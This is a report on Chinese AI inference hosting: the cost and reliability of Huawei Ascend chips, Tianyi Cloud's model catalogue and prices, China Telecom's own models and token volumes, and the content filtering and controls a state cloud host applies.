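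The H800 may have been better value than the 910B, despite its higher price. Two H800 servers cost 482,424 yuan a month, 40% more than two of the cheapest 910B servers. If an H800 generates 1,850 tokens per second and a 910B about 970, the Nvidia card produces 90% more tokens. The comparison again relies on large, well-tuned systems, but it suggests that customers who chose the 910B for R1 paid somewhat more per token for Chinese hardware.

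### What can go wrong on Ascend

Engineers from Huawei and SiliconFlow tuned the software in the CloudMatrix384 study for that hardware. Other users may have a harder time, as Yu (2026) found in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*. On a single machine with 16 Ascend 910 accelerators of 64 GB each, Yu ran two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller model in the series that followed V3. One version graded other models' answers, and the other had an added vision component for questions about images.

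Neither ran properly until Yu made 12 changes to vLLM-Ascend, which adapts a popular open-source inference engine to Huawei's chips. Some faults crashed the program at once. Others appeared only when a real request arrived, after a seemingly normal start-up. The most worrying fault corrupted the answers without raising an error. It occurred when Yu split the vision model into two stages and the software mishandled the data passing between them.

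Yu turned off several features meant to increase speed because they caused errors or made the service unstable. Under sustained load, the chips still had memory-addressing faults that crashed the process, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it if it had failed. The grading service worked best with about four streams of requests. With six, the queue grew, total output fell, and each stream ran at roughly a fifth of its earlier speed.

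Both models eventually worked correctly, and the vision model matched or beat its reference scores on two benchmarks. Yu concluded that the hardware was capable but that engineering work made up most of the cost of using it. The study covers one machine, one version of the software and two unusually demanding models, and Yu expected later releases to fix several of the faults. The limit of four streams is especially weak evidence of Tianyi Cloud's capacity.

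The findings help explain why customers might choose a hosted service. Tianyi Cloud can find and fix such faults once for all its API customers, while a customer that rents bare 910B servers may have to do it alone. The faults may also explain why a host would keep some Nvidia machines for customers who want a private DeepSeek service quickly.

### Ascend support in 2026

DeepSeek began to support Huawei's chips more openly with the preview of V4 in April 2026. According to EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia*, the company had tested its method of splitting experts on both Nvidia and Ascend chips and adapted V4 to run on Ascend. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence said the same day that its software could run V4-Flash on more than eight chip designs, including designs from the Chinese firms Hygon and Moore Threads. Some of the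 work of adapting V4 was therefore ready on the first day, whereas in February 2025 hosts had to adapt V3 and R1 after DeepSeek released them.

Model support still varied between inference programs. By July, Yu was running V4-Flash through vLLM-Ascend, while the newest DeepSeek model on Huawei's list of models supported by MindIE-LLM was V3.2. V3.2 needed 32 of the older 64 GB cards, twice as many as R1.

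That summer, after a transcript of a private investor meeting leaked, people disputed how much of DeepSeek's computing ran on Huawei's chips. In the transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's latest generation. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) tested this claim with engineering estimates and found the four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference, but put Nvidia's advantage at eight or ten to one for training the most advanced models.

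Cunningham also estimated that 16,000 Ascend chips could plausibly handle DeepSeek's paid traffic, but found no proof that DeepSeek had used them for V4's initial training. Reuters had reported that Ascend chips did some of the training, but "training" can also mean refining a finished model, which takes much less computation. The distinction matters less for Tianyi Cloud's claim, which was about inference, where Huawei is most competitive. Huawei's newer 950 series supports FP8, so a host that bought those chips could skip the conversion to integers.

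Tianyi Cloud was also looking for chip suppliers other than Huawei. At China Telecom's trade fair in Guangzhou in December 2026, the Chinese chipmaker MetaX presented a platform for smaller businesses that it had built with Tianyi Cloud around MetaX's C550 chip, ITBear reported. Software written for Huawei's Ascend chips must be adapted to run on MetaX chips, so each new supplier adds engineering work.

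A new joint venture is meant to reduce that work. On 26 November 2026 Tianyi Cloud and Infinigence (无问芯穹), which specialises in running AI models on different kinds of chips, opened Beijing Yixin Intelligent Technology (翼芯智能). Tianyi Cloud's chairman, Hu Zhiqiang, also chairs the venture, and a Tianyi Cloud vice-president runs it. According to NetEase, the venture will build a faster inference engine for the main domestic chips in Tianyi Cloud's pool, starting with models such as DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen. It plans to sell the technology to government bodies, financial firms and computing centres.

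The stated aims are to produce more tokens per chip, lower the cost of inference and turn fixes made for individual projects into a product that customers can reuse. Tianyi Cloud had been advertising its own inference engine for Chinese chips since February 2025, so the venture suggests that the company still saw considerable room for improvement.

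## Other Chinese models and the role of state clouds, 2025 to 2026

DeepSeek accounted for less than a third of Tianyi Cloud's model catalogue by August 2025. Its manual for that month lists 29 entries for the cloud's API. Nine are DeepSeek models and nine are from Alibaba's Qwen family. Six are from foreign companies: three Llama models from Meta, two Gemma models from Google, and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Zhipu supplied two ChatGLM models, and Baichuan, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and China Telecom itself supplied one model each.

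### The catalogue and its prices

The foreign models had apparently gone by the following summer. *息壤 API*, a page on a third-party price tracker, lists 35 models on Xirang in June 2026, including DeepSeek-V4, Zhipu's GLM-5.1, Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The only one based on an American model is the distilled R1 that DeepSeek built on Llama. Tianyi Cloud may have dropped the foreign models partly because they were old, but age can't be the whole explanation, since the list still includes Qwen-VL-Chat, which dates from 2023.

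By December, China Telecom was selling more than 140 models through TokenHub, its platform for buying and managing tokens, according to *中国电信的“Token 账本”* (宁, 2026). TokenHub also includes partners' models and computing power, so this total is not directly comparable with the tracker's 35.

The tracker lists these June prices for Xirang, in yuan per million tokens. The last column shows the cost of a request with 2,000 input and 1,500 output tokens. The same request cost 0.032 yuan on R1 in 2025.

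| Model | Input | Output | Cost of the request (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 24 | 0.060 |
| GLM-5.1 (prompts up to 32,000 tokens) | 6 | 24 | 0.048 |
| GLM-5 (prompts up to 32,000 tokens) | 4 | 18 | 0.035 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2 | 3 | 0.0085 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1 | 2 | 0.005 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0015 |

DeepSeek charged 3 yuan for input and 6 for output on V4-Pro, according to the same tracker's *DeepSeek API* page. Tianyi Cloud charged four times as much for V4-Pro and the same as DeepSeek for V4-Flash.

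Unisound's *model hub* also lists V4-Pro at 12 and 24 yuan, and Tencent Cloud lists it at $1.74 and $3.48, which is almost the same at seven yuan to the dollar. The three companies probably copied an earlier DeepSeek price, since they are unlikely to have arrived at the same one independently. DeepSeek then undercut them. A private developer had little reason to buy V4-Pro from Tianyi Cloud in June, though a state firm that wanted a state-owned host might have accepted the higher price.

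Tianyi Cloud had also cut its free trials, from 25 million tokens on each DeepSeek model a year earlier to 500,000 on V4-Pro. It sold programmers five monthly plans, from 29 yuan for 25 million tokens to 699 yuan for 680 million, according to the tracker's page on Tianyi Cloud. The plans cost a little over 1 yuan per million tokens, but covered only GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 and worked only in coding tools.

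In November China Telecom extended the idea to ordinary phone customers with a unit called the "Tianyi token", which they can exchange for use of different models. The cheapest plan costs 9.9 yuan a month for 1,000 units, enough for 1.25 million input tokens or 357,000 output tokens on GLM-5.3, according to 新华网's *中国电信推出Token经营统一量纲“天翼词元”* (2026). That is about 7.9 yuan per million input tokens and 27.7 yuan per million output tokens. Customers in six provinces and cities could pay from their phone credit. The platform picked a model for each task unless the customer chose one.

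### China Telecom's own models

China Telecom's only model in the August 2025 manual was TeleChat-12B, which was small by that year's standards. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its successors, which have 105 billion, 438 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters. A team from China Telecom and Huawei trained them on Ascend chips with MindSpore, Huawei's counterpart to the American framework PyTorch. The largest used 8,192 chips, which RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* identifies as 910Bs. The 105-billion-parameter version became an open model in January (MindSpore, 2026). The series still trailed the leading American models on key benchmarks, according to KrASIA's *China Telecom trains AI models on Huawei chips*.

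Liu and colleagues describe one difficulty of moving to new chips. Before a large training run, they compared the model's error, or "loss", on different hardware platforms and found that the results diverged as training went on. The first loss values matched, so the model was calculating its answers correctly and the fault had to be in how training then adjusted the weights. By comparing intermediate values, the team traced the fault to an inconsistency in weight decay, a rule that shrinks the weights slightly as training proceeds. Once they fixed it, the loss curves agreed. The claim of training "end to end" on Ascend therefore needs qualifying, because the training run may have been wholly Chinese, but the developers used other hardware to check their work.

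China Telecom formally launched Xing4.1-Preview on 4 December 2026. The model has 285 billion parameters, uses 17 billion of them for each token and accepts up to a million tokens of text. China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab describes the 285-billion-parameter design in *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) and reports pretraining it on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards, again with MindSpore.

The lab fitted the design to the 910C, which is good at multiplying large matrices but has relatively little memory bandwidth and is weaker at the smaller operations between multiplications. It therefore chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones, which raised training throughput by about 10%. To reduce the work of reading long texts, one component selects the earlier tokens that matter most, the model attends only to those, and several layers share the same selection. In a Huawei simulator, this raised the speed of processing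 256,000-token prompts to 4.68 times the baseline, though the lab warns that real deployments may do less well.

Only 81.8% of the cluster was usable at first. Engineers found more than 150 potential faults in its computing, network and storage equipment and raised the usable share to 99.1%, according to ITBear科技资讯's *中国电信开源285B大模型 全流程国产昇腾训练*.

Xing4.1-Preview came joint third for agent tasks and third for coding in SuperCLUE's November rankings, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). It scored 96.2 for agent tasks, against 96.6 for the leaders, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. Those are their makers' lighter models, so the result is only weak evidence of how Xing compares with the same companies' flagships. 量子位 also reports that the weights are open, but *TeleChat to Xing4* confirms an open release only for a smaller, 29-billion-parameter model in the series.

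China Telecom now competes with the companies whose models it sells, and it also uses their techniques. The attention methods in Xing come from DeepSeek's published work, and the shared selection comes from Zhipu. So far China Telecom has featured its rivals' models more than its own. The tracker's June list includes no TeleChat model, and the coding plans offered only DeepSeek and GLM.

Automatic model selection could change that, because China Telecom's platform selects the model with the best estimated value for each task. Xing4.1-Preview lists at 1.5 yuan for input and 6 for output, so the sample request costs 0.012 yuan, a fifth of the June price on V4-Pro. A cheap in-house model could receive much of the traffic even if nobody set out to favour it, and customers would have to trust the carrier's judgement of quality.

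### How much of China's AI use goes through state clouds

China Telecom's chairman, Ke Ruiwen, said in December that the company had handled more than 120 trillion tokens in October, about 15 times as many as at the start of the year. That is roughly 3.9 trillion a day, a small share of national use, though estimates of the national total differ. State television put daily use above 500 trillion tokens by June, according to IT之家's *中国日均词元调用量突破500万亿，国产大模型稳居全球第一梯队* (2026). A month later, 张 (2026) put it at 180 trillion in *WAIC·现场*.

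| Tokens | Period | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,944 trillion | All of 2025 | Models sold through China's public clouds | 中华网 |
| Over 500 trillion a day | June 2026 | National use | IT之家 |
| 180 trillion a day | July 2026 | National use | 张 |
| Over 120 trillion | October 2026 | China Telecom | 宁 |

China Telecom's share is about 0.8% using the higher national figure and 2.2% using the lower. Both shares are probably too high, because national use likely grew between the summer and October.

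The 2025 figure comes from a promotional article, 中华网's *江苏电信发布智云TokenHub一站式融合Token服务平台 加速Token经营转型赋能* (2026). It averages 162 trillion tokens a month and allows a fairer comparison because it excludes traffic from big internet companies' own apps. China Telecom was handling about 8 trillion tokens a month at the start of 2026, or 5% of that average, though the market had presumably grown well past its 2025 average by then.

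Much of China Telecom's traffic also comes from TeleAgent, its own assistant for office work and other multi-step tasks. TeleAgent was using more than 3 trillion tokens a day by December, equal to over three quarters of the company's daily average in October. Some of this use comes from staff. ITBear科技资讯 reports that an internal trial of Xing in TeleAgent covered more than 700,000 employees. Agents also inflate token counts, so a carrier can report enormous growth without reaching many more people. He Zhongjiang, who chairs China Telecom's AI company, estimated that an agent user consumes about 10 million tokens a day, around 1,000 times as many as someone using a chat program.

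The revenue from these tokens is also modest. At 1 yuan per million tokens, roughly the rate in the coding plans, October's 120 trillion would be worth 120 million yuan, while Tianyi Cloud's total revenue averaged about 10.3 billion yuan a month in the first half of 2026. Ke put revenue from "intelligent services" at more than 8 billion yuan by October, up over 70%. That growth implies only about 4.7 billion yuan for the first ten months of 2025, so the category must be narrower than the "intelligent revenues" of 12.3 billion yuan the company reported for 2025.

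The national totals are not broken down by host, so they cannot be used to rank the carriers against ByteDance or Alibaba. When China Telecom's Jiangsu branch opened its own token shop in June 2026, it offered more than 180 models and bought access from Alibaba Cloud and SiliconFlow as well as Tianyi Cloud, which suggests that Tianyi Cloud has a narrower range of models than those two suppliers.

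The three state carriers, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, all added DeepSeek in February 2025 and turned to selling tokens in 2026. In June 2026, China Mobile's Jiutian and China Unicom's Yuanjing were among the first ten services to meet a performance baseline set by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, according to IT之家's *中国信通院联合10家企业启动“Token服务能力攀登计划”* (2026). The baseline required services to produce at least 55 tokens a second, begin answering within 0.9 seconds and complete 99.9% of calls. Tianyi Cloud was not among the ten, but neither were Alibaba and ByteDance, so its absence is weak evidence that it could not meet the baseline.

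China Mobile also leads AI Huanxin, an open platform that brings together central state enterprises, private companies and researchers under the guidance of SASAC, the state-assets regulator, and other government bodies. China Daily's *Innovation platform for smart tech launched* (2025) describes the platform's aim as speeding up China's AI industry. Because China Mobile leads the platform rather than China Telecom, SASAC's support for state-run AI does not automatically send customers to Tianyi Cloud.

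Judging by token figures, state clouds seem to play a minor role nationally in distributing open models. The case for calling them a main channel is that TokenHub had more than 70,000 customers by December and that China Telecom can add AI charges to its customers' phone bills, but the consumer plans are too new to have proved much. State clouds matter more in government and state industry, where token totals miss part of their work. When Tianyi Cloud installs R1 inside a city's own system, as it did in Dongguan, the traffic may not appear in any count of public cloud use.

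China Telecom is also trying to sell tokens abroad. On 13 November it opened a cluster of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips to serve customers in Southeast Asia over undersea cables. The company's slogan is that the computing power stays in China while the service goes overseas. Foreign customers' requests would run in China, on machines controlled by a Chinese state company.

### What a host controls

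Tianyi Cloud checks both users' questions and the model's answers. The August 2025 manual lists separate error codes for questions and answers that fail, but both come with the same message, which apologizes for being unable to provide information on the question and offers to help with something else. A programmer can tell from the error code that the filter was responsible. But the message reads like a refusal written by the model, so someone using the finished app may not know whether it came from DeepSeek's model or Tianyi Cloud's filter.

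The customer gets a third error code when the checking service itself fails, so Tianyi Cloud apparently prefers to return no answer rather than an unchecked one. The error table does not list the subjects the filter blocks.

Chinese law gives hosts a strong reason to filter. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. Under the measures, providers, including companies that offer a model through an API, are responsible for the content they generate. If they discover illegal content, they must stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. If they find a user breaking the law, they must warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep records and report this too.

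A company that builds a public chatbot on Tianyi Cloud's API is also a provider and cannot leave these duties entirely to its host. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must file their algorithms with the regulator. An app that calls a model already on file can usually follow a simpler process, registering locally and displaying the model's name and filing number. The measures do not cover tools that an organisation uses internally and does not offer to the public.

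Tianyi Cloud also has account-level controls. It enforces rate limits and can ban an API key, after which the customer must use a different key or ask staff to lift the ban. The newer platforms give customers their own controls. Jiangsu Telecom's platform lets a company restrict its staff to approved models, cap each employee's spending and cut off use in real time. It also screens text, images, audio and video, and keeps encrypted audit logs for at least 180 days. Investigators could use the records that help finance departments track costs to identify a user.

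These layers complicate safety testing. A test of R1's downloaded weights measures the model's own refusals, but a hosted version adds filters and may use quantised weights, so results for one do not apply to the other. The June performance baseline covered only speed, delay and reliability.

A host can also withdraw a model. Unisound, for example, marks DeepSeek-V4-Pro as "offline soon". On its own API, DeepSeek scheduled the names "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-reasoner" for retirement in July 2026, with V4-Flash replacing them. Tianyi Cloud was still selling the original R1 and V3 that June, which it could do because it had the weights. Customers can therefore keep using a hosted model after its developer retires it, but only for as long as the host offers it.

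An organisation that runs its own copy avoids both risks, because its requests do not pass through Tianyi Cloud's filter and it has no key that can be banned. DeepSeek and Tianyi Cloud can stop providing updates or repairs, and the authorities can order the organisation to shut the system down, but neither company can readily recall the model. An appliance gives its owner much the same independence, as long as it works without contacting the supplier. If the owner offers the model to the public, the legal duties apply, and the owner has to build or buy the checks that a host would have supplied.
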